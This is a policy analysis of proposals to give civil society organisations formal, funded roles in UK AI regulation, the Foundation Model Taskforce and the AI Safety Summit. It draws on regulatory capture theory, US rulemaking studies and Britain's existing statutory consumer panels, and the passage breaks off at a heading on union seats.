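# Formal and funded roles for civil society in AI governance: regulators, the UK Foundation Model Taskforce and the AI Safety Summit

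## The 2023 proposal and the bodies it was aimed at

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies how data and AI affect people, proposed giving civil society organisations a guaranteed, paid part in decisions about AI in Britain. These are bodies outside government and business that speak for a group or a cause, such as consumer groups, trade unions, advice services and charities. The institute's report, *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), made 18 recommendations to the government. The tenth was that ministers open "formal, funded channels" for civil society into the work of Britain's regulators, a new government unit called the Foundation Model Taskforce, and the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host. The eleventh was to provide money to build up the organisations themselves, including small local ones.

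### The White Paper, the Taskforce and the Summit

In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a White Paper (a statement of planned policy) presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023, the UK government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, each in its own field. The Financial Conduct Authority would apply them in finance, for instance, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in pharmaceuticals. The principles were safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a decision made with AI and get a wrong one put right. The government planned no new AI regulator and, at least at first, no new AI law, and the principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to have "due regard"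 to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but would drop that plan if their monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, said there were more than 95 existing regulators in evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). The White Paper gave oversight of the whole system to "central functions", teams inside government that would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones, check how well the framework was working and support the regulators. They would also help firms test products, inform businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those of other countries.

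The plan gave civil society a loosely defined role. The UK government promised to "continue to convene a wide range of stakeholders", mentioned trade unions and advocacy groups by name, and wanted its monitoring data to include "seldom heard voices". It did not offer anyone a seat or a budget, and it had yet to work out how best to gather views from industry and consumers.

For some groups, the central functions mattered more than any regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that no regulator had clear overall charge of large parts of the economy, including recruitment, policing and the running of welfare benefits. A trade union worried about hiring software could go to the data protection or equality regulator, but each covers the whole economy with limited resources, and there was no employment regulator to approach. A channel into the regulators alone would therefore have done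 little for that union.

The Taskforce and the Summit dealt with a different layer of the technology, foundation models. These are large AI models, trained on vast quantities of data, that can do many tasks and that companies build other products on. The usual example in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sector regulators are poorly placed to oversee these models. A fault in a model can appear in every product built on it, but a sector's regulator mostly deals with the firms that use those products and may have no way to regulate the model's developer.

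On 24 April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the Covid vaccines taskforce. Its first brief was largely industrial. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it was to build Britain's own capability, get safe models into wide use, and "bring together government and industry experts". By 18 June the emphasis had moved to research on AI safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named the Taskforce's chair and added academia to the list of experts. The Taskforce also took over the advisory work of the AI Council, an outside committee that had served ministers since 2018.

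The Summit was meant for governments and companies to agree on how to assess and reduce the most serious risks from AI. In its first announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 June, the UK government promised to bring together "key countries, leading tech companies and researchers". The phrase "civil society" appears once in the announcement, in a quotation from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

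In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that it was "disappointed" that these announcements, the government's first communications on the Taskforce and the Summit, "omitted any reference to civil society expertise or participation". Strictly speaking, the complaint overlooks Hassabis's reference to civil society, but it was right about what the government itself had offered.

In September, the UK government added civil society to the list of those the Summit would bring together, a week after the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable with a cross-section of civil society groups. The official page *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* listed them too. On 19 September, ministers reported in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that they had set up the central AI risk function, one of the teams from the White Paper, with expertise from "government,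 industry, and academia". The White Paper had promised that this team would draw on civil society as well. A list in a ministerial statement is weak evidence of whom officials talked to. Still, within six months the government had dropped civil society from its description of the risk function and added it to its description of the Summit. That October, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Communications and Digital Committee that it would be "crucial" for organisations that represent affected people to be able to feed into the risk function, because they are often the first to understand what AI is doing to those people.

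The Taskforce has changed its name three times. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (Kyle, 2025). It is now a directorate of the government's science and technology department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still has no legal power to make companies share their models. An organisation with a seat there might therefore influence what the institute tests and what it tells ministers, but could not use the seat to make a developer hand anything over.

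### What Recommendations 10 and 11 ask for

In Recommendation 10, the Ada Lovelace Institute called on the government to involve civil society organisations "meaningfully", "particularly those representing vulnerable groups". The explanation names consumer groups, trade unions and groups that represent underrepresented and vulnerable people, and adds the central functions to the list of places where they should have a role. It is also more cautious than the heading, describing the channels for involving them as something the government "could consider".

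The case for paying civil society organisations to take part rests on how they are funded. Many are short of money, especially those that run front-line services or work with vulnerable communities, and they will stay away if nobody pays for their time. Others get most or all of their income from large companies, so their positions may not be independent. The groups that can afford to join an unpaid process may therefore be the ones backed by industry. The institute warned that participation could then become an opportunity for regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. It cited as precedents a partnership between government and charities in health, and Open Banking, a British scheme for sharing bank data, which was praised for appointing civil society members to its expert groups and criticised for not funding them.

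Recommendation 11 proposes ring-fenced funding and "pooled support" to teach a range of organisations, including local ones, about AI and give them the resources to deal with regulators and the central functions. The institute had in mind union branches, local community organisations and groups for people protected by equality law. These organisations would hold users of AI to account, help individuals navigate complaints procedures, and report harm.

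This might help in a case that the law firm AWO worked through for the institute, in which an employer uses an AI system to manage shifts. AWO thought it unlikely that a regulator would prevent the resulting harms by enforcing the law, and impractical for individual workers to enforce their rights. A union branch with some training could at least notice that the same thing was happening to 30 people, and report it. It is less clear who would receive the report, because one of the intended recipients, an "AI ombudsman" that would take up individual complaints, existed only as a proposal elsewhere in the same report.

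Neither recommendation includes a figure. For regulators, the institute offered a comparison with other fields where safety is paramount, such as civil aviation and medicines, which have regulatory budgets of around tens of millions of pounds a year, or more. For civil society, it gave no sum, no number of seats and no rule for choosing who fills them. Recommendation 10 also does not state what a regulator must do after listening to civil society.

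In the summary at the front of the report, Recommendation 10 mentions only "formal channels"; the word "funded" appears in the detailed version 30 pages later. The institute's shorter policy briefing, also titled *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), has the same discrepancy between its summary table and its detailed text. The summaries do mention funds and pooled support in Recommendation 11, but those funds are for holding the users of AI accountable. An official who read only the table could fairly conclude that the places in the Taskforce's work and at the Summit would cost nothing.

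Recommendation 10 does not define "formal" either. A formal channel is a standing route into a decision that rests on law, terms of reference or a contract, so officials cannot open and close it at will. Donelan's roundtable was not a formal channel, because nothing obliged her to hold another. A funded channel is a formal channel whose participants are paid for their time, expertise or costs. A charity with a government grant to study AI does not have a funded channel if the grant gives it no route into a decision. The Open Banking appointees had such a route but were not funded.

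Organisations can campaign without a formal role or funding, but ministers are free to ignore them. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, started its own AI taskforce to draft an employment bill and lobby for it in the same week that the government's Taskforce announced its advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*.

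### Consultations, seats, complaints and panels

Governments that want to show they have listened can point to several quite different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

An open consultation is the most familiar way for civil society to take part. The government publishes proposals with a set of questions, anyone may reply, and officials read the replies and decide. Ministers told the UK Parliament that more than 400 individuals and organisations had answered the consultation on the White Paper. The government chose the questions, and one asked whether respondents agreed that regulators were best placed to apply the principles, rather than asking who should apply them. The UK government's *AI regulation* (2023) consultation ended, as consultations do, with a published outcome, after which respondents had no further role.

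A standing seat makes an organisation or its nominee a member of the group that advises or decides, for as long as the group exists or the term lasts. The Open Banking appointees had such seats. The advantage is mostly timing, because a member can object while a proposal is still a draft and ask at the next meeting what became of the objection. But a member's presence can also lend the result some respectability, even if the member lost every argument.

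In some regulated markets, an eligible organisation can bring a "super-complaint" about a widespread harm, and the regulator has to answer it. The organisation chooses the subject and timing, which it can't do through a consultation or a seat. Another of AWO's cases for the Ada Lovelace Institute involved a lender that uses AI to analyse biometric data, such as faces or voices, in mortgage applications. Applicants would find it especially hard to detect that the system had treated them badly. AWO noted that super-complaints might bring the problem to the Financial Conduct Authority's attention. It listed no such route for the shift-scheduling case, or for a third case about a chatbot that advises benefit claimants.

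A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who learn about a question and then make recommendations. By design, none of them speaks for an organisation. The institute had convened one, the Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 50 people from varied backgrounds considered what the public expects of technologies such as facial recognition.

It is also why a panel cannot stand in for the groups in Recommendation 10. Surveys and panels are good for finding out what the public wants, or would want given time to think. In a national survey that the institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, 62% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% wanted clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. Those findings can help a minister decide whether to legislate,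 but they are of little use to a regulator trying to find out which product is cutting people's hours, and whose hours it is cutting. The people who suffer from a particular system are also often a small minority. A panel of 50 that mirrors the population may include one person on a given benefit, or none, while an advice service might see several in a morning. The advice service will also still be there next year, when someone needs to check whether the regulator did what it promised.

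Organised groups have the opposite weakness, because they arrive with a position and answer to members, clients or funders. A union speaks first for its members, whose interests can differ from those of customers or of workers who never joined. A consumer group's seat on a committee is therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks, and a well-run panel doesn't show that anyone has heard from the unions. The White Paper's passage on monitoring names both civil society groups and seldom-heard members of the public as sources of a wide range of views, whereas Recommendations 10 and 11 cover only organisations.

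## Why regulators might need organised civil society, and the objections

A regulator might want to involve a trade union or an advice charity in its work because the group knows things that officials don't, will argue with the industry, can take up cases for people who can't do so alone, or may make the public more willing to accept the outcome. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and they call for different arrangements. A group that supplies information mainly needs someone to read what it sends, whereas one that has to challenge an industry needs some power.

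### Harms that regulators do not see

An adviser who has read forty rejections by hiring software may notice that most went to people with gaps in their work history, a pattern that an applicant can't see from a single rejection. The Ada Lovelace Institute relied on this kind of knowledge when it argued that consumer groups, unions and advice services could help regulators identify risks from AI.

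Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had made the same point about nursing homes three decades earlier. Suppose that an inspector, the owner and the residents' council agree on a new way of getting hot meals to residents. The inspector will return in a year, but the residents eat the food every day, so they will be the first to know whether the arrangement works, and whether it works only during inspections.

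AI has comparable cases. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps a public register of automated systems in government. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) points to it as a source on many uses of technology by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Central government departments often have no regulator of their own, so an outside register may be the closest they come to being inspected. Parliament is another source. A minister's answer there in November 2025 disclosed some of the information about two generative AI tools in asylum cases, and Open Rights Group then used published material to question whether the tools were accurate.

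Groups also see only what their members and clients can see. The Trades Union Congress, or TUC (2023), asked for a law that would make employers keep an up-to-date register of the systems they use, for workers and job applicants to consult. The request suggests that unions did not already know which employers were using which systems. The TUC did know how employers behave, and a regulator drafting guidance could use its warning that they would "routinely argue" that automated processing was necessary for an employment contract. Such necessity is one of the grounds on which data protection law allows a fully automated decision.

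A regulator can also investigate for itself. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, spoke to about 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, its main finding was that many of them were probably leaving decisions entirely to software without realising it. A union or charity could not easily have established this from outside. But the exercise took ten months and reached a tiny share of the country's employers. A union or advice service is probably most useful before such an exercise begins, in telling the regulator which employers to approach.

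Companies could gather this knowledge themselves, and many do consult people outside the firm. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared the aims of such consultation in 56 guidance documents with what 130 people who work on AI systems reported doing. The guidance aimed to shift some power to affected communities and to spot risks early. The practitioners mostly involved outsiders to make the product more valuable to customers or to comply with rules. This was a convenience sample, with 99 of the 130 recruited through a paid survey platform, so it can't show how common each practice is. The motive still makes sense, because the customer for shift-scheduling software, for example, is the employer, and a supplier can please the employer without meeting anyone who works the shifts.

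### A counterweight to industry

Regulators need to talk to an industry to write sensible rules for it. *Making Good Financial Regulation*, a publication on how financial firms can co-opt their regulators and how to prevent it, calls this contact "natural and normal" and uses the word "capture" only where special interests gain disproportionate influence. In an article in 1991 and a book in 1992, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a way to keep the contact while avoiding capture. Their proposal, tripartism, gives public interest groups a full third place in regulation, alongside the regulator and the firm.

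Their argument begins with only two players, a firm and a regulator. The firm can either comply with the purpose of a rule or cheat. The regulator can be lenient, overlooking technical breaches so that the firm can find the cheapest way to achieve that purpose, or strict, enforcing every line. The payoffs below are illustrative. The firm's payoff comes first in each pair, and the regulator's payoff represents the benefit to the public.

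| | Regulator is lenient | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Firm cheats | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm does better by cheating, whether the regulator is lenient (5 instead of 4) or strict (3 instead of 0). The regulator likewise does better by being strict, whatever the firm does. Both end up with 3 when they could have had 4, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

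Repeated inspections can change which choice is better for the firm. Suppose the regulator starts out lenient and then copies what the firm did at the previous inspection. A firm that always cheats collects 5 at the first inspection and 3 at each later one, or 32 over ten inspections. A firm that always complies collects 40. More generally, let *d* be the weight the firm gives to each inspection relative to the one before it. Complying for ever is worth 4/(1 − *d*), and cheating for ever is worth 5 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is better whenever *d* is above one half, so cooperation can last if the firm expects further inspections and gives them enough weight.

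Regulators and firms are more likely to cooperate when the same inspectors deal with the same few firms for years and have wide discretion. Unfortunately, these conditions also make capture more likely. Regulators have traditionally guarded against capture by rotating staff and writing tighter rules, but this also destroys the relationships that made cooperation possible.

Ayres and Braithwaite treated capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. Suppose the regulator gives weight *a* to the firm's payoff and 1 − *a* to its own. If the firm cheats, strictness is still worth 3 to the regulator, because both sides get 3. Leniency gives the firm 5 and the regulator 0, so its value to the regulator rises from 0 before capture to 5*a* after it. Once *a* passes 0.6, the regulator prefers to tolerate the cheating, and the firm can get 5 every time.

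A smaller degree of capture is useful. When the firm complies, the regulator gets 5(1 − *a*) from strictness and 4 from leniency, so it prefers leniency once *a* exceeds 0.2. When *a* is between 0.2 and 0.6, the regulator leaves honest firms alone and still punishes cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite called this "efficient capture". In their theory, a good regulator has some sympathy for the industry, and the third player's job is to keep that sympathy from going too far.

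They would give the third player, a public interest group, all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. If a captured regulator then lets a cheating firm off, the group can see this and enforce the rule itself. That cuts the firm's payoff from 5 to 3, which is less than the 4 it would have got by complying.

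The group also makes capture more expensive. Suppose winning over the regulator costs the firm 0.8 per inspection, which is worth spending to raise its payoff from 4 to 5. If the firm must also win over the group at the same price, it spends 1.6 to gain 1. Each further group with the same powers adds another 0.8.

Each of the group's powers depends on the others. Without the right to go to court, the group can only complain, and the firm keeps its payoff of 5. Without a seat in the negotiations, it hears of a deal only afterwards, and its protests may force the firm to pay for a second remedy. Without information, it can't tell honest firms from cheats. If it thinks there is an even chance that a firm is complying, being strict is worth 4 to it on average and holding back is worth 2, so it attacks every firm. Ayres and Braithwaite used this to answer the fear that campaigners are zealots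 by nature, because they thought much of the zealotry comes from being shut out.

A firm may still try to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the group's position to be contestable, because appointing another body to watch it would only raise the question of who watches that body. Rival groups should be able to compete for the role, their leaders should face election, and members should be able to see what their representatives agreed to. This doesn't require many people to pay attention. One of the two had headed a federation of Australian consumer organisations that put representatives on government committees. Few consumers read the representatives' reports, but enough insiders did that representatives occasionally lost the job.

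Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical, and the evidence they had from practice was mixed. A study of workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states linked more involvement by organised labour to less effective enforcement. But it measured involvement by the number of complaints, and bad enforcement may provoke more of them. Studies of workplace safety committees found few zealots, and a more common problem was that workers were disorganised or gave way to managers.

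The theory only partly fits Recommendation 10, the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for formal, funded channels. Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism mainly for enforcing laws that a legislature has already passed, whereas Britain's AI principles had no legal force in 2023. The recommendation also covers only participation and money, not a right to see the regulator's files or to take anyone to court. In the example above, the captured regulator could still let the firm off while the group watched. The group might embarrass both in the press, which would have some value, but the model gives no reason to expect that to be enough.

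A regulator can favour industry without having been captured by it. Open Rights Group's *DUA Bill*, a briefing on what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, objected to a clause that would have the data protection regulator weigh innovation and competition alongside enforcement. If Parliament requires a regulator to consider those things, persuading the regulator cannot remove the duty. A group that dislikes the balance has to lobby Parliament, as Open Rights Group did by backing an amendment to remove the objectives.

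### Who turns up

Civil society groups also have to exist before regulators can give them a role as a counterweight to industry. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson, explains why they often don't. A rule on scheduling software might cost five suppliers £2 million each and benefit a million workers by £20 each. The workers have twice as much at stake in total, but each supplier can spend £100,000 on lobbying and still come out far ahead if the rule fails. Each worker would get the £20 whether or not they joined the campaign, and one more subscription would make no visible difference to its chances. The sensible choice for every worker is therefore to leave the campaign to the others.

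Olson thought that large groups get round this mostly by compulsion or by offering something that only members receive. A union helps its members with grievances, and the subscriptions they pay for that help also fund its lobbying. Benefit claimants and people turned down by a lender's software have no such subscriptions to pool, so they are likely to stay unorganised unless someone else pays. This is the best economic argument for the word "funded" in Recommendation 10. However, Olson's reasoning predicts less organising than there is, since people join environmental and civil liberties groups out of conviction, for no private return. His milder conclusion, that diffuse interests will organise less than their numbers warrant, has held up better.

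American rule-making shows how large the gap can get. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, tracked who contacted the US Environmental Protection Agency about its limits on toxic air pollution, from before each draft appeared until after the rule was final. Before the agency published a draft, industry had an average of 84 informal communications with it per rule and public interest groups had 0.7, a ratio of 120 to one. Once a draft was open for public comment, industry supplied about 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%.

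This did not require corruption. If the agency changes a rule too much after publishing the draft, American courts can make it hold another round of comments, so staff try to settle the content before the draft is published. To do that they need facts about industrial processes, which the companies have. The agency generally doesn't have to record these early conversations. Wagner and colleagues also described how bargaining can start again after a rule is final, when companies sue and then negotiate a settlement. In a case about wood preservatives, 267 individuals and groups had commented but only three groups went to court. Two environmental organisations that had won points during the comment stage were not among the three, and the litigation undercut those gains.

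Judges correct little of this. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 air toxics rules. Sometimes the agency acts before the public can comment. E&E News' *Critics slam EPA’s tactics that delayed air toxics requirements* reported that, before hearing from local residents, the agency gave steelmakers and coke manufacturers until 2027 to meet stricter limits. It held hearings only after granting the delay.

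Counts of letters and phone calls don't measure influence, and a company has more to discuss than a campaign group does when a rule covers the company's own emissions. Air toxics rules are also unusually technical. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) studied a wider set of 125 rules from three American agencies between the early 1980s and 2009. They found that officials took seriously the outsiders who engaged, and that these exchanges affected the rules, though the agencies' practices differed a good deal. But extensive dialogue wasn't always inclusive, and the earlier research they reviewed had found that poorly funded groups often dropped out. If officials listen to the groups that take part, funding groups to take part may well do more than giving them a new right to speak.

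British government departments publish lists of the outside organisations that ministers meet, but these would miss most of the contacts the American researchers counted, which were between companies and the officials doing the drafting. The government's 2023 plans for AI also leaned towards industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that ministers relied largely on industry to understand where the technology was going, and that the teams scanning for new risks were to do so partly "by convening industry". Businesses unsure about the rules were also getting a "sandbox" (a supervised setting for testing products) and an advice service run jointly by several regulators, but there was no equivalent for citizens who wanted to know how to complain.

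### People who cannot enforce their rights alone

For the Ada Lovelace Institute, the law firm AWO rated how well British law would protect people in three hypothetical cases, involving shift scheduling, biometric mortgage checks and a government chatbot for benefit claimants. It looked at each stage of protection, from the organisation's duties beforehand to an individual's chances of winning a remedy.

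| AWO's question | Shifts at work | Mortgage | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove it? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

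The mortgage applicant is the best protected of the three, because of institutions that the other two lack. The Financial Conduct Authority focuses on one sector and has strong powers, and a free ombudsman settles individual disputes. The shift worker depends on the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which each have to cover the whole economy. AWO thought it unrealistic to expect reliable protection from them and said they "have not always made full use of the powers they have". A worker acting alone would need to bring a civil claim for a breach of data protection law. An employment tribunal could hear some other claims, but only from people with the right employment status or a characteristic that equality law protects. Neither route helps much if the software has only made the job worse. The benefits claimant can appeal and go to an ombudsman, but compensation may not cover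 all the consequences of bad advice.

The middle row matters most for civil society. AWO thought that nobody in these cases had a good chance of finding out what had happened and proving it, and the mortgage applicant, who had the best remedies, was among the worst placed to do so. A free ombudsman can't help somebody who doesn't know there is anything to complain about. An organisation that sees many cases might spot the pattern in all three, and it might also have to bring the claim for the shift worker.

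These are lawyers' judgements about hypothetical cases, made for an organisation that was arguing for reform. AWO also assumed that Parliament would pass the data protection bill then before it. That bill fell when the government called the 2024 election, so the ratings describe a legal position that never fully took effect. On the work scenario, however, the ICO's later inquiry is consistent with AWO's assessment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the inquiry found employers often rely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, although the regulator also saw benefits in the tools for employers and candidates. The inquiry covered hiring rather than scheduling, but the regulator and the laws are largely the same.

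An organisation can help someone continue a legal challenge that few people would pursue alone after losing the first round. University of Birmingham's *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks* recounts how one citizen, with help from the human rights organisation Liberty, challenged the police use of live facial recognition in court. The High Court rejected the claim, but the Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful, partly because it breached the right to privacy and partly because the police hadn't gathered enough evidence that the software didn't discriminate by sex or race.

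Liberty needed lawyers and sustained funding to do this, but not a seat on any official body. The enforcement argument therefore mostly supports Recommendation 11, on funds and training, and gives weaker support to the formal channels in Recommendation 10. Organisations that litigate also have to choose their cases, and will tend to take those that could change the law, leaving the many smaller ones to advice services and the courts. Civil society experts told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the courts already have long backlogs.

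### Public acceptance

The legitimacy argument is that people will accept rules on AI more readily if those affected helped make them. Ayres and Braithwaite went further and counted participation as a democratic good even where it doesn't improve the decision.

There is some public demand for consultation. Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI* reported TUC polling in which about 70% of workers supported a statutory right to consultation before employers introduce new technology. The TUC has an obvious interest in that result, and the question was about employers consulting their own staff, not unions sitting on a regulator's committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people who should make sure that AI is used safely, and the most popular choice was an independent regulator, at 41%. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the most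 popular choice was the companies that develop AI, at 43%, but only 17% of over-55s chose those companies.

None of this shows that people would trust a regulator more because a consumer group had advised it, though they might if they had heard of the group. Of the four arguments, the one about trust has the least support as a case for involving organisations. It works better for citizens' panels, whose members can claim to resemble the public.

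### Objections and replies

One objection is that Parliament already represents the British public, and voters can replace its members. On this view, a minister who wants light rules on AI has a mandate for them, while a charity that wants heavier ones has only its own opinion. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that voters have most influence when a legislature passes a law and much less when officials apply it. By then the law's supporters have stopped campaigning, but the firms it regulates are still contacting officials. A group that presses the regulator to do what Parliament decided therefore supports elected government. This reply is much weaker for decisions that no legislature has made, which included most of the British framework in 2023. In those cases a group can fairly ask for a hearing and for reasons, but a veto is harder to justify.

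Another objection is that the groups may not represent the people they are meant to speak for. Fewer than one in four British employees belong to a union, and the people on AWO's imaginary shift rota may well not be among them. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted the point, but wanted the group best able to *contest* a cosy arrangement, whether or not it represented everybody. It could even be a business lobby. Car rental firms, for example, would make good critics of lax rules on car quality, and flour millers of a deal that kept wheat prices high. This is a good answer if the group is there as a counterweight or a source of information, but not if it is there to make the outcome legitimate, because a knowledgeable critic with a private interest has no claim to speak for the public.

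Speed is a more practical worry, since AI companies release new models every few months and committees that meet just as often may not keep up. In the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency brought oil companies and environmental groups together to negotiate fuel standards. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, had little enthusiasm for repeating the process because building trust among so many parties had been slow and difficult. Supporters of participation reply that a quick decision saves no time if a protest later overturns it. In 2023 the UK government allowed itself at least a year to put the first version of its framework in place, so a few weeks of meetings would hardly have delayed it. The objection is sound when officials have only days to decide whether a newly tested model is dangerous. That is too late to recruit a consumer panel, which is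 an argument for appointing one earlier and agreeing when officials may act without it.

Some of the questions are also very technical. A tenants' association won't have much to say about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and secrecy may keep it out of model testing anyway. But civil society has specialists too. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that civil society groups and academics, along with some companies, had carried out many of the best-known assessments of AI systems, often without the developer's permission and with little access to the system. Wagner and colleagues argue that long, intricate rules make participation expensive, so even expert public interest groups can afford to engage with only a few of them. On this view, a lack of expertise is partly a lack of money. Non-specialists can also report much of what regulators need to know, such as whether workers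 can get a person to look at a wrong decision.

The last objection is that a group can be captured as easily as a regulator. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they underrate the "subtle and multifarious influences" of interest groups, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

 

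In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a firm has to buy influence, and each extra group raises the total price. In practice, a representative may come to like the people they negotiate with, or soften an objection for fear of losing their seat, and the firm pays nothing for either. Some groups also take industry money before they join the process. The reply to these objections is contestability, meaning that other groups can compete for the seat, but this depends on rivals who know enough to notice the problem and can afford to take over. Following AI takes time and expertise, so a government that funds only one group will probably have no such rivals.

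## Standing seats and complaint powers in the work of regulators

British law already guarantees consumer and worker representatives a role in the work of several regulators, and lets some organisations bring complaints that a regulator must answer. Parliament designed these arrangements for fields such as banking, telephones, energy, workplace safety and low pay. Firms in those fields now use AI, so the arrangements give a fair idea of what a formal channel into AI regulation could do and where it might fail.

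### Consumer panels

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must maintain the Financial Services Consumer Panel to represent people and small businesses who use financial services. It is a statutory consumer panel, meaning a body representing consumers' interests that a regulator must by law maintain or consult. The FCA recruits members through open competition, and the Treasury must approve the choice of chair. Members have backgrounds in fields such as consumer advocacy, debt collection and technology, but they sit as individuals, and no charity or consumer group has a right to appoint a member.

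The Financial Services Consumer Panel meets twice in most months, once as a full panel and once in working groups, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). FCA staff present their work to the panel, sometimes at an early stage. The panel reports its main concerns to the FCA's board every month and has a budget for research. In a project with the polling firm YouGov, it found that only 30% of consumers knew which product or service they needed when they started making a financial decision. It used the result to argue that new rules on financial help should take account of events such as divorce or debt, as well as products.

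The FCA must consider what the panel tells it and publish responses from time to time. It does not have to agree with the panel or answer each point by a fixed date.

In 2025–26 the panel asked the FCA to make clearer what good and poor uses of AI look like. It also wanted senior managers to be accountable for AI-driven decisions and firms to be able to explain them. In June 2026 Charlotte Clark, an FCA director, told an event in Parliament that the regulator focuses on outcomes and accountability under its existing rules and does not write rules specifically for AI. DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026) reports that she pointed to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers. The panel supports the duty but has warned the FCA against relying on it alone in risky or complex areas, a warning the FCA can receive every month without changing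 its approach.

It is hard to tell how much influence the panel has. It reports that the FCA took account of its feedback on Firm Checker, a tool that helps people find out whether a financial firm is genuine. It also welcomed a rise in the limit on protected bank deposits to £120,000, having previously argued for a higher limit. But this is the panel's account of its own work, and the limit may have risen for other reasons. In the same report, the panel complains that FCA consultations are "often geared towards industry responses". If that is still true more than two decades after Parliament gave the panel its legal footing, the panel's seat within the regulator has not done much to help other consumer groups.

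The FCA also has considerable influence over the panel's agenda. In an April letter to the panel's chair, the FCA (2026) listed seven priorities for the year, including one covering AI, digital assets and Open Banking. It promised to involve the panel early "where possible" and asked it to limit its board reports to two or three themes. The FCA acknowledged that the panel has an independent voice and its own priorities, but the panel meets only twice a month, and the regulator's requests could easily fill that time.

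The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to have a similar panel, called the Communications Consumer Panel. Ofcom appoints its members with a minister's approval. Ofcom must consider the panel's advice and give the panel the information it needs, subject to commercial confidentiality. A panel that can ask for documents depends less on what staff choose to present, although confidentiality may well cover the most interesting facts about a company's AI system.

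This panel would be a sensible place to discuss issues such as customer-service chatbots. At the June event, Ofcom's Cristina Luna-Esteban said that many telecoms companies already used simple chatbots, which often gave customers a poor experience, and that Ofcom would publish research on AI in the sector later in the year. However, a panel for phone and broadband customers cannot help someone rejected for a job by an employer's software.

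### Citizens Advice and the energy companies

Citizens Advice, a charity whose local offices give free advice on debt, benefits and much else, became the statutory advocate for energy consumers in 2014, when the government abolished the public body that had done the work. It now has the role in England and Wales, while a public body called Consumer Scotland has it in Scotland. Energy companies pay for the work through a levy.

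Citizens Advice has two advantages over a consumer panel. It sees individual cases, including those of vulnerable customers and people facing disconnection, and it can formally require suppliers and the energy regulator, Ofgem, to provide information. If clients reported that a supplier's chatbot was refusing them affordable payment plans, Citizens Advice could count the cases in its own records and then ask the supplier how many plans the chatbot had refused. A panel would first have to persuade the regulator to ask.

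This arrangement partly provides the third player that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted in regulation. The advocate has information and regular access to the regulator, but it cannot fine a supplier or change the terms of its licence, so it relies on Ofgem to act. The limits became clear in 2021, when wholesale gas prices rose and more than two dozen suppliers collapsed. Citizens Advice had repeatedly warned that Ofgem was letting weak companies into the market. Ofgem tightened its checks on new entrants in 2019, but many fragile firms were already trading, and households paid billions of pounds for the failures through their bills.

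### Union seats

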